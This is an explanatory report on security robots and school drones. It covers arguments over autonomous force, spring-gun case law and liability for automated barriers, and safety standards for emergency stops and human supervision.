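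Software can also repeat a mistake, such as taking a crutch for a rifle, in every school that uses it, whereas one officer's mistake is limited to that officer. If the 40 or so drones at Deltona High School all ran the same program, they could all make the same error. Supporters can reply that an engineer could correct every drone overnight, which nobody can do with police officers. That is a real advantage, but the correction usually comes after the program has hurt somebody and an investigator has found out why. Human pilots have a milder version of this problem, since a single team in Austin serves all the schools and may share bad habits.

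### Asaro's moratorium

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), Asaro draws on these difficulties to make a general argument against robots that use violent or lethal force. He calls the central difficulty the "deadly design problem". Designers normally try to keep robots from harming people, but the designer of an armed police robot has to decide when it should harm them.

A machine that uses force or restraint on a person without a human decision needs rules it can apply. Existing rules rely on human judgments about whether someone is able and willing to do harm. Asaro accepts that software might recognise raised hands, but he thinks many other parts of the law would be much harder to program. He also says in his draft that American rules on police force fall short of international standards, so a robot that followed them perfectly would still be dangerous. He asks researchers to stop designing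 such robots and to consider laws against them.

He has also argued, in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, that police officers almost always justify lethal force as self-defence, but "a robot has no right to self-defense".

The best reply is that a robot, having no life to defend, can wait longer than an officer can. It can let a man aim a rifle at it and act only when he starts shooting at other people. Asaro's draft acknowledges that the law also allows force in defence of others. Allowing robots to use force only against someone already shooting people would avoid much of the guessing about intentions that he thinks machines cannot do. Without such a robot, pupils trapped with a gunman may have no help for several minutes, so a ban could also lead to deaths.

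This reply shows that a machine could, in some circumstances, be right to use force by itself, but it is a much weaker argument for replacing the pilots of today's drones. The airsoft player was already shooting at somebody, so the narrow rule would not have protected her either. Under that rule, a drone could also target a police officer who was returning fire. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he feared even a human pilot might mistake an officer for the shooter. As long as a pilot can respond within about five seconds, pupils without an autonomous drone would still have the help of a piloted one, rather than waiting several minutes for any help.

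Asaro also doubts that exceptional uses stay exceptional. American police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots, he says, but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants. The use of school drones may already be expanding in a similar way. Marston says that they would not break up a fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. Within a year, the company also stopped needing an officer's permission, though it still asked for it.

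Some critics would not accept the pilots either. The Policing Project recommends a moratorium on police using robots for any force, lethal or not, while a task force studies the subject. EFF wants bans to cover drones and pepper spray. These critics think a human decision is not enough if the police department has poor oversight.

### What the public accepts

In 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots for deadly force, then dropped it after a public backlash, according to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022). Police would still have made the decision, so the protest was not about autonomy. The reversal shows that opponents were loud enough to change the vote, but not how many people agreed with them.

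Surveys offer only indirect evidence on this question. In a 2021 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, 61% of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. People who oppose these weapons may still accept a drone with a siren in a school.

For *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a video of an autonomous guard robot using a non-lethal device on one of three visitors. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did. But people who trust a robot in a video may not agree to let one patrol their child's school.

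Florida plans to ask parents, students and staff whether the drones make them feel safer. Those answers will be useful, but people can feel safer with a system that is likely to hurt the wrong person. The state could also ask who should authorise the use of pepper gel, and whether people would accept its use without any authorisation. It should include deaf and disabled students, since they bear more of the risk.

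### Holding a person

Holding someone can become more dangerous with every minute, whereas a blow or a burst of spray is over in a moment, even if the injury lasts. A person pinned face down may be unable to breathe, and their struggle for air can look like resistance. The US Justice Department warned about this in a 1995 bulletin, *Positional Asphyxia—Sudden Death*, and told officers to get a suspect off his stomach as soon as they had handcuffed him.

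Hospital staff are expected to monitor patients throughout restraint. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, says in *Violence and aggression* (2015) that staff must be able to check a restrained patient's airway, breathing and vital signs, and should not routinely hold anyone for more than ten minutes.

Confirmation at the start is not enough for a machine that holds people, because an operator who then turns to another screen will not notice when the person stops moving. One solution is to make the robot hold on only while the operator keeps pressing a control, and let go if the operator releases it or the connection fails. Powered gates already use a similar control when their safety sensors are not working. This design may occasionally free a dangerous person, but a robot that kept its grip after losing its connection could suffocate them with nobody watching.

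A net allows even less control, because the robot that fires it cannot take it off. Before using one, police would need someone close enough to cut the person free.

The Policing Project proposes that a police robot should not intentionally touch people without consent or obstruct their movement, except to protect them in a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. Under this rule, a police robot could block the way into a burning room. But the Undaunted robot that kept a suspect at bay beside a trash compactor in Atlanta would have broken the rule if it had belonged to the police.

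The rule would also prevent a robot from blocking a doorway to keep a suspect inside. If lawmakers allowed that, the robot should at least clear the door as soon as the fire alarm sounds, just as a delayed exit lock in a shop must release.

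## What does the law let an unattended device do, and who is liable?

Judges had to decide what an unattended machine may do to a person long before security robots existed. Their cases involved spring guns, which were loaded firearms with a wire running from the trigger to a door or across a path. A spring gun shot whoever moved the wire, without anyone confirming the shot, and the person responsible for it was often miles away.

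### Three spring guns

In 1820 an English court decided in *Ilott v Wilkes* that a trespasser who knew about the spring guns in a wood could not sue after one of them shot him. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) recounts how strong public protest led Parliament to change the law in 1827. The new Act made it a crime to set a gun intended to kill or badly injure an intruder, unless the gun protected a house between sunset and sunrise.

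The shooting in *Bird v Holbrook* happened before that Act. Holbrook grew tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home, and thieves had taken flowers and roots worth more than £20. He set up a gun with wires about 15 inches (38 cm) above the paths and posted no notice. Bird, who was 19 according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a case summary for law students, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him above the knee.

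In 1828 the Court of Common Pleas let Bird recover damages. Chief Justice Best thought the missing notice showed that Holbrook wanted to injure intruders, because a gun can't deter people who don't know about it. Another judge, Burrough, gave a reason that would have applied even with a notice on the wall: "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." If Holbrook had been in the garden himself, he would have had no right even to detain Bird.

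The best-known American case concerns a trap in an empty Iowa farmhouse. Intruders had been breaking in for ten years, and the owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, had boarded up the windows and put up signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed, rigged to fire when somebody opened the bedroom door. Mr Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the gun blew away part of his shin bone.

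A jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 to punish the Brineys. Moore (1971) upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney*, writing for every justice but one. He relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under its rule, a landowner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, and nobody may kill or maim someone just to protect property. Katko had already pleaded guilty to larceny, but he could still recover damages. The dissenting justice, Larson, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure intruders or only to scare them.

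Iowa has since made such traps a crime. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) covers anyone who sets, anywhere, a gun or trap that a person is meant to trigger and that can seriously injure them. It makes no exception if the person shot turns out to be a dangerous criminal.

In May 1970, Don Ceballos of San Anselmo, California, found pry marks on his garage door, so he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire when the door opened. Two days later, while Ceballos was out, a 16-year-old boy removed the lock with a crowbar and opened the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. The boy had no gun or knife. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he appealed, arguing that the law would have let him shoot a burglar himself.

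In *People v. Ceballos*, Burke (1974) rejected the appeal for a unanimous California Supreme Court. He held that Ceballos could not lawfully have shot the boy in person either, because nobody was at home and the burglary threatened only property. Burke also objected to the device itself, because someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while a deadly device is "without mercy or discretion" and may just as easily kill a child or a firefighter. In an earlier Virginia case, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the door.

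Burke therefore refused to apply the Restatement rule in criminal cases. Under that rule, a man who rigs a gun to his door is innocent if a murderer opens it and guilty if a boy does, although he did the same thing in both cases. Burke thought criminal guilt should not depend on this kind of luck.

### Does better software change the rule?

The Restatement rule limits how much force a device may use, no matter how sophisticated the device is. A robot that identified car thieves without error could tell them to leave, but it could not shoot them, because a guard could not. By the same reasoning, an American owner could probably defend using a barrier strong enough to kill against a driver who is about to run people down, but not against one who hasn't paid for parking.

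Burke's second point, about discretion, depends on what the device can do. Bohlen and Burns named three abilities that devices lacked: telling a lawful visitor from an intruder, choosing the right degree of force, and giving a warning when the law required one. A patrol robot with a loudspeaker can now warn people, and a school drone can sound a siren first. Software can also classify what a camera sees, but at Kenwood High School it mistook a crisp packet for a gun. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) compares such robots with the shotgun trap in the Briney farmhouse, but using a robot that observes, warns and waits is easier to defend legally.

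The law is harder on an owner whose deadly device harms someone by mistake than on one who makes the same mistake himself. A householder who shoots a harmless visitor has a defence if he honestly and reasonably took the visitor for a violent burglar. He is also protected if an employee makes that mistake. But according to a comment on the Restatement rule that Burke quotes, the owner of a deadly device escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous.

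Bohlen and Burns admitted that this difference looks odd at first. They explained that requiring the householder to have actually believed he was in danger protects innocent people. However suspicious the visitor looks, a person on the spot always has some chance of seeing what is really happening.

Suppose a guard and a machine each shoot one harmless visitor in a hundred, and the guard's mistakes are all reasonable. The guard's employer may owe those visitors nothing, while the machine's owner owes damages to all of them. An owner therefore has a legal reason to have a person confirm each shot, even if that person is no more accurate than the software, because a person can hold the belief that the defence requires. It is doubtful whether a court should accept that defence from an operator who approved a picture in three seconds, especially if he approves every picture he sees and so hardly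 forms a belief about any of them.

The law generally excuses a man who fires carefully at an attacker and hits someone who suddenly steps into the street. Bohlen and Burns thought the same excuse might apply to a device that protects sleeping people at an hour when almost nobody but a burglar would come in. They found no decision that supported this, and the excuse would not cover most security systems, which operate in places full of innocent people.

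A robot has no right to self-defence, as Asaro noted, but a person may have that right against a robot. In the United States, self-defence requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a proportionate response. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) points out that a robot is only property, so a person who feels threatened by one may be justified in destroying it. In the paper's example, a tired person is walking home at night with a robot following at a steady distance. When the robot speeds up to overtake, the person attacks it. The person's fear could be reasonable even though the robot was only trying to pass. Because few people know how robots behave, Zhu and colleagues think courts should require less to justify self-defence against a robot than against another person.

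### Fences, spikes and loud bangs

Courts have long allowed barbed wire, even though it too can injure a lost child as easily as a thief. In 1899 a Massachusetts court ruled against a trespasser who was hurt on a barbed wire fence. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American decision that made an owner liable to a trespasser for an injury from such a barrier.

They reasoned that the injury is usually slight and that the fence is visible by day. At night, people still have a kind of warning because they know such fences are common. Most would-be trespassers therefore stay out, and the owner has no other practical way to guard a long boundary. More recently, the Arizona Court of Appeals (1986) held that putting up a lawful four-strand barbed wire fence does not mean the owner knows it is likely to cause death or serious injury.

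The law's tolerance of these devices has limits. Fence owners have had to pay for cattle that became tangled in loosely strung wire, because a properly built fence would have been safer and just as effective. Massachusetts banned barbed wire within six feet of the ground along public sidewalks. An owner who uses an unusual device must also take reasonable steps to warn people who are likely to come across it.

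Courts have treated alarms similarly. In an English case from 1857, a man touched a wire that set off a loud explosion, which knocked him down and slightly injured his face and eyes. He could not recover damages under the spring-gun law because there was no evidence that the device was designed to kill or seriously injure.

A siren, a strobe light or a clearly marked gate is closer to a fence than to a spring gun. Security fog is less familiar, so a shop that installs it should put up a notice. A steel plate hidden in the road surface is the least like a fence, because it can kill a driver or cyclist who sees nothing until it moves. Flashing lights and a few seconds' delay before it moves give people some of the warning that makes a fence acceptable.

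### When the police send a machine

Police may use force in situations where a property owner may not, but international standards require that force to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if there seems to be no reasonable alternative, so pepper-spraying a man who has already put down his knife is unnecessary. Force is proportionate only if the likely harm is not excessive compared with the threat, so shooting a fleeing shoplifter is disproportionate even if it is the only way to stop him.

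The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) applies these principles to particular weapons, with special attention to crowds. It also requires police to plan ahead to avoid or reduce the use of force. In 2016 two UN human rights experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, recommended that police be banned from using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control at assemblies. They allowed remotely controlled force, but only with the greatest caution. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies.

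Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In his 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he urged states to bring their laws on police force into line with international standards and asked the Human Rights Council to keep working on autonomous weapons. He made his main argument about police machines in a 2016 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*. He argued that a soldier may often attack someone for being an enemy fighter, but a police officer must protect everyone, including the suspect, and judge what that person is doing now. He concluded that a weapon without meaningful human control has no place in policing. He also thought the law should hold officers to a higher standard when technology gives them more control, as a remotely operated robot may do by keeping them out of danger.

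His argument is strong for weapons that can kill, but it leaves open what counts as meaningful control. An officer who watches a suspect through a robot's camera for ten minutes clearly has it, but a reviewer who has only a few seconds to look at one enlarged picture may not.

American constitutional law raises a similar difficulty because courts ask whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the force, given what the officer knew at the time. If software made the choice, there is no officer whose knowledge a court can examine. *Regulating Police Robots* calls the existing regulation of police robots "anemic" and considers extending the rules on officers' conduct to robots.

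Existing rules mostly concern equipment. Since 2022, California has required local elected bodies to approve a policy before police use military-style equipment, including remotely controlled vehicles, so San Francisco's supervisors had to vote on lethal robots that year. In December they reversed their initial approval, banned such use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Oakland police had also sought permission for armed robots, then dropped the idea. A 2015 North Dakota law barred police drones from carrying lethal weapons but not less-lethal ones. None of these measures depended on whether a person or a program would decide to use force.

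In Dallas in 2016, after negotiations with a gunman broke down, police chose to use explosives, drove a bomb-disposal robot to him by remote control and detonated the charge. Because officers made that choice and the robot only let them carry it out from a distance, the case is a poor example of a machine deciding to kill. In the same year, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect, which shows that a remotely controlled robot can also help officers avoid lethal force.

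### A barrier and a cyclist

Most injuries to bystanders will lead to a claim for damages, and several people may be partly responsible. In an invented example, a city closes a shopping street to traffic with a rising steel plate. A delivery van drives in too fast after the cut-off time, and radar raises an alarm. An operator at a monitoring company in another town sees the van on one camera for four seconds and approves the alarm. The van gets across, but the plate comes up under a cyclist behind it and breaks her hip. A sensor loop in the road was supposed to hold the plate down if anyone was above it, but it did not detect her carbon-fibre bicycle.

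She can first argue that the city was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a light beam that detects bicycles would cost €10,000 over ten years, and without it the street has a one in ten chance of a €200,000 injury over the same period. The expected harm is €20,000, so under this test the city should have bought the beam. The city's case would be weaker still if cyclists had already reported near misses, as the guards at Germantown had before the mail van crashed.

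The city may argue that the operator approved the alarm, but this is unlikely to excuse the city. It paid for an operator because it knew the radar would sometimes be wrong, and it could foresee that the operator would sometimes make mistakes too.

The cyclist can also claim against the manufacturer. In the United States, she would usually try to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, or that the manufacturer failed to warn buyers that the loop could miss bicycles. If the manual did warn them and recommended a second sensor, but the city left the sensor out to save money, the city bears more of the blame.

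In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes such a claim easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. The new directive explicitly includes software, so a faulty classifier can count as a defect. A company that substantially modifies a barrier, when the original manufacturer doesn't control the change, can also be liable as its manufacturer, and this could include a contractor who rewires the safety loops.

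She still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, which could include requirements in the EU's machinery rules and AI Act. An operator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her for a defect. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so her case against the city would depend mainly on national law.

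The cyclist's third claim concerns the operator. If she was plainly visible and the operator had time to press stop, approving the alarm was careless. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work, so she would sue the monitoring company. She may lose part of her compensation if she ran a red light, and the van driver may owe a share for speeding.

Public bodies often have legal protections that a shopping centre lacks. People can sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment. Choosing to put barriers on a base probably counts as such a decision, but breaking a mandatory safety rule does not. The government would therefore have a weaker defence if a base ignored the military's four-second minimum. City and state immunities vary widely. Individual officers usually avoid paying damages for violating someone's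 constitutional rights unless earlier law clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Courts have decided few cases about robots, so an officer who uses one in a new way may avoid damages.

English law gives bystanders more help when the police injure them directly. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided that officers owed a duty of care to an elderly woman they had knocked over while arresting a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield. A police barrier that struck a cyclist would be a similar case. If the police failed to raise the barrier and an attacker drove through, his victims would usually find it much harder to win a claim, because English law seldom makes public bodies liable for failing to protect people from someone else.

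This gives a public owner reason to worry more about false activations than missed ones, even where missed ones would kill more people. Requiring human confirmation therefore reduces the owner's legal risk whether or not it makes the street safer. A private owner's risk may be more balanced, since American courts sometimes hold businesses liable for failing to protect customers from foreseeable crimes.

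Immunity can also affect how much the cyclist receives. Suppose her losses come to €200,000, and a court finds the city 50% responsible, the manufacturer 30% and the monitoring company 20%. Some legal systems let her collect the full amount from any one of them, and the three then settle the shares among themselves. In others, each pays only its own share, so she gets €100,000 if the city is immune.

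### When the operator takes the blame

The monitoring company would probably pay, but the operator might lose his job, and newspapers might name him. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, although he had little control over what happened.

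One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had been supervising the aircraft, suddenly had to fly it by hand with unreliable instruments, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused more on those mistakes than on the automation that had left the pilots poorly prepared to take over.

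The invented operator is in a similar position. The record will show that he approved the alarm, though he did not choose the camera angle, the sensor or the four seconds, and "operator error" is a convenient explanation for everyone else. Investigators in the British rail industry similarly tended to stop their inquiries at the signaller's slip or lapse.

Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. The signaller at Redcar, for instance, could easily have checked the gates. A fair inquiry would ask whether a competent person with the same picture, time and controls would have prevented the injury. If ten of twelve trained operators shown the cyclist's four seconds of video also approved the alarm, dismissing the original operator would not make future cyclists safer.

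### What contracts and logs can change

A contract between the city and the monitoring company cannot take away the cyclist's rights, because she never signed it. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her. But a contract can settle who reimburses whom and who must carry insurance. It can also prevent some injuries, for example by limiting how many sites one operator watches, requiring a second camera, and forbidding the company to punish operators for refusing doubtful alarms. It could also name one party responsible for testing the sensors, which nobody tested properly at Germantown.

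The terms can also make things worse. If the company pays a penalty for every answer that takes longer than five seconds, its operators will learn to approve quickly. If it must cover all losses from alarms its staff approve, the city and the manufacturer have less reason to fix the sensor. It makes more sense for each party to pay for the failures it can prevent.

After an accident, the log may be the only reliable record of what happened. It should show when the alarm appeared, when the operator approved it and when the plate began to move, all timed by the same clock. It should also keep what the operator saw, because an investigator who spots the cyclist in a clear recording from another camera could assume that the operator saw her too. For the same reason, it should include the software version, any sensor faults and the other alarms waiting on his screen.

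Owners can use logs to find problems before anyone is hurt. If operators approved 400 alarms in a row, in two seconds each, the owner can see that confirmation isn't working. The same record would help the cyclist's lawyer argue that the city knew, or should have known, so an owner may be tempted to record less or delete logs early. To prevent that, a law or permit could require owners to give a copy of the logs to an outside body and to keep their own for at least as long as an injured person has to sue. Under the EU directive, that is normally three years after the person learns of the injury, the defect and who is liable. A system that overwrites its recordings after 30 days may erase the evidence before the person has found a lawyer.

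## What do design standards require for stopping and overriding a public-facing robot?

Design standards try to prevent injuries, partly by specifying how a machine must stop and who can stop it. Most of these rules come from factories, where trained adults work beside machines bolted to the floor. A patrol robot moves among members of the public of all ages, including some who want to switch it off to commit a crime, such as stealing a car.

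### Four functions that people confuse

Someone who asks whether a robot has a stop button may mean any of four functions.

| Function | What sets it off | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone near the machine presses a button | End the dangerous movement and keep the machine stopped until a person resets it |
| Protective stop | A sensor detects a person or a fault | Pause the movement, often with an automatic restart once the way is clear |
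| Remote stop | An operator elsewhere sends a command | Stop the machine, as long as the connection works |
| Release | A trapped person or a rescuer uses a handle, valve or button | Free the person, which may require the machine to move |

A machine can have one of these and lack the others. At Germantown in June 2005, the loops in the road correctly triggered a protective stop, but the car still hit the half-raised barrier. If the barrier had pinned somebody, an emergency stop would not have helped, because the barrier had already stopped.

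### What an emergency stop has to do

The main rules are in the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850. A person must be able to start the emergency stop with a single action, at any time and in any operating mode. The emergency stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not restart the machine.

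The standard also says nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing an emergency stop. This is easy on a lathe, because a stopped lathe is nearly always safer than a spinning one. But stopping a fire shutter halfway lets smoke through, and stopping a vehicle barrier may let an attacker through. ISO 13850 exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, an exemption that would cover an air bag.

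ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, so a maker can't substitute it for other protection. A robot that could run into people still needs sensors or a soft bumper.

An electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts, drops or locks.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
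- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors off. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists category 1 for the emergency stop on the company's robot arms. Category 2 is more useful for a protective stop, after which the robot resumes work.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

Suppose a rising steel plate has trapped a cyclist's leg. The plate has to move a few centimetres in the right direction to free the leg, but if the emergency stop only switches off the hydraulic pump, the valves may hold the pressure and keep the plate where it is. Many robot arms also stay in place after losing power, because their brakes lock.

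ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to include other actions, such as reversing the movement, but gives no rules for them. It also notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnet that holds a piece of metal in a machine tool. The button beside a road barrier could therefore lower the plate as well as stop it. An attacker could also press the button, so the owner has to put it where a guard can reach it but a driver can't.

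Robots that balance have the opposite problem, because they fall over without power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid robot's height as 163 cm and its mass as 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops 70 cm in a fall, it releases about 450 joules. Japan limits a new fire shutter on an escape route to 10 joules. The person underneath the robot could be a toddler, although only part of the robot's energy would go into them.

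A humanoid should therefore kneel or sit down before its motors switch off, which makes category 1 the natural choice. This takes time, and the robot may have to swing an arm or take a step to keep its balance, and could hit somebody as it does so. Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unable to meet this requirement, and that nobody has yet published a standard test of how well these robots keep their balance.

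A four-legged robot is steadier and lower, but it also folds up when its motors lose power. This is fairly harmless on open ground, but on a staircase the robot could slide down onto the people below.

### How reliable does the stop have to be?

A stop function can fail unnoticed until someone needs it, as the unwired loops at Germantown did. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls, grades these functions by how often they fail dangerously, from level a (least reliable) to level e (most reliable). A level d function fails dangerously once every one million to ten million hours of operation. Prather and Keller explain that industrial robots typically need level d for functions that guard against the highest risks.

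A hypothetical fleet of 100 patrol robots, each working ten hours a night, would run for 365,000 hours a year. At level d, the fleet would have one dangerous failure of the stop every 3 to 27 years. At level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, it could have nearly four a year. A failure only hurts someone if the robot needs to stop before anyone has found the fault, so frequent testing reduces the danger further.

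This figure covers broken parts, not whether the sensor recognises a person. Suppose each robot passes 20 people a night and its working sensors overlook one person in 10,000. The fleet would pass 730,000 people a year and overlook 73 of them, more than one a week, and the maker could still truthfully advertise level d.

Prather and Keller make the same criticism of applying these levels to balance. Whether a robot stays upright depends on the floor, its load and who bumps into it, so failures per hour are a poor measure. They suggest borrowing the approach used for self-driving cars, where engineers also study accidents that happen without a malfunction.

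### Which standard covers a patrol robot?

There is no safety standard written for robots that guard places or confront people. The nearest ones leave gaps.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Places where the public has access |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Most guard work |
| Draft revision of ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and professional use | Flying robots, military and "public force" robots, anything faster than 20 km/h |
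| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots | May need extra requirements for security and life-safety systems |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that balance | Places where the public has free access |

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) covers only mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the version of the revision that national bodies voted on, is much broader. It would cover stationary, mobile and wearable robots, with clauses on stopping, restarting, autonomous decisions and moving a robot in an emergency.

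A robot dog that a private company runs at an apartment complex would probably fall within that scope, but the same robot owned by the police probably would not. The school drones that can ram a gunman fall outside it because they fly and exceed the speed limit, either of which would exclude them. Police forces and armies usually write their own specifications, which would explain the exclusions, but the robots left out are the ones most likely to use force.

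In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* page still listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval, with the 2014 edition in force. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a testing company's webinar advertisement, refers to a 2026 edition, so the revision may be close to publication or already published. A buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to.

UL 3300 is the North American counterpart, published in April 2025 by the standards organisation UL. It covers commercial robots that run without a trained person stepping in, as a patrol robot may between alarms. It sorts robots by height and mass and sets speed limits and obstacle-detection requirements for each class, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. Robots with arms must not trap anyone, and robots must signal their position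 and direction with lights and sounds.

UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) warns that robots in security or life-safety systems may have to meet additional requirements. A patrol robot's certificate is therefore some evidence of how it drives but little evidence of how it confronts a suspect. At the end of 2025, OSHA added UL 3300 to the standards that its recognised laboratories can test against, according to UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations*. This makes certification easier to get but does not require every robot owner to get it.

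Standards for balancing robots are less developed. ISO 25785-1, the first safety standard for robots that could become unstable without power, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of other balancing robots to standards such as ISO 13482. But the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 states only that a robot should minimise instability, and Prather and Keller found that the wheelchair tests it relies on do not cover self-balancing machines.

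### Who may press the button?

In a factory, anyone should be able to stop a robot in an emergency. The sensor maker Leuze says people must recognise an emergency stop without thinking, which is why the button is red on a yellow background. UL 1740, an older American robot standard, requires the emergency stop to be readily visible and accessible, according to a summary by Intertek.

On a patrol robot, the people who most need the emergency stop button are bystanders who have never seen the machine. They may be afraid to reach toward it while it is moving, and a small child or someone lying on the ground may not be able to reach a button on its back. A button at each end helps, but the bumper and sensors still have to protect anyone who can't press one.

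A thief can press the emergency stop button as easily as a bystander can. ISO 13850 allows a shroud to prevent accidental presses, but a cover that kept thieves from pressing the button would also hinder a frightened bystander. The standard also requires a person to reset the stop by releasing the button itself, so an operator in Bogotá cannot restart a robot in Atlanta until someone goes to the robot and releases it.

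If a robot only watches and talks, its owner can accept the risk that a thief will press the stop button. The button stops the robot's legs or wheels, but the cameras and the alarm to the control room can keep working because they don't endanger anyone. The cameras would record the thief pressing the button, and a guard would come to see why the robot stopped. A robot that protects by physically holding people would lose much more from one press, which is another reason not to build security around restraint.

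Remote controls need strong protection against strangers, because someone who breaks into the system could start or steer a whole fleet. The draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on unauthorised use, wireless controls and single controls that command several robots. A sensible arrangement is to make it easy for anyone nearby to stop a robot, but require a login to start or steer it.

A remote stop also depends on the operator's attention. If one person supervises 20 robots and each needs three minutes of attention an hour, that person has no spare time. A robot that needs stopping will have to wait until the operator finishes with another. None of the standards described here sets a maximum number of robots per operator.

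### Force limits measured on adults

No sensor prevents every collision, so designers also limit how hard a robot may press. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document on robots that work beside people in factories. It allowed a sustained force of up to 140 newtons on the chest, 220 on the thigh and 65 on the face. It doubled the chest and thigh limits for brief impacts, but not the face limit. According to The Robot Report, ISO has since merged the document into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

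These limits are strict compared with the 400 newtons that the European gate standard briefly allows in a narrow gap, but they assume an adult body. A bumper 70 cm above the ground would hit an adult in the thigh, where the limit is 220 newtons, but a toddler in the face, where the limit is 65 newtons even for an adult. A robot that stays within the thigh limit could therefore hit a toddler's face with more than three times the force allowed for an adult's.

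The figures come from experiments with fit, healthy volunteers of working age, and a spokesperson for the British standards body asked in Raconteur whether such data were valid for robots in public places. For ethical reasons, researchers can't press on children until it hurts, and frail old people may break a bone before they feel much pain. A footnote to some of the measurements used in the draft of ISO 13482 tells designers to consider whether the numbers suit elderly people and children.

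UL 3300 requires robots to respond appropriately to "vulnerable persons", a group that includes people at greater risk because of their age or a physical or mental condition. UL Standards & Engagement's *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes these provisions as only the first steps. Roberta Nelson Shea, who is responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, told Raconteur that no safety devices had been designed to detect children reliably.

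Until there is better data, the cautious choice is to keep robots slow, light and at a distance from people. Prather and Keller explain that one ISO report on robots in public areas introduces a "shy distance", a minimum gap between the robot and untrained, inattentive bystanders. Keeping a distance works for people of every age, provided the robot detects them.

### What changes in Europe in 2027 and 2028

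The Machinery Regulation, one of two European laws that affect these robots, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work without constant attention from an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and warnings to a person elsewhere.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera. If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. The law therefore requires a human on the loop, and a broken connection is a reason to stop the machine. Like the ISO draft, the regulation does not cover machinery built specially for the police.

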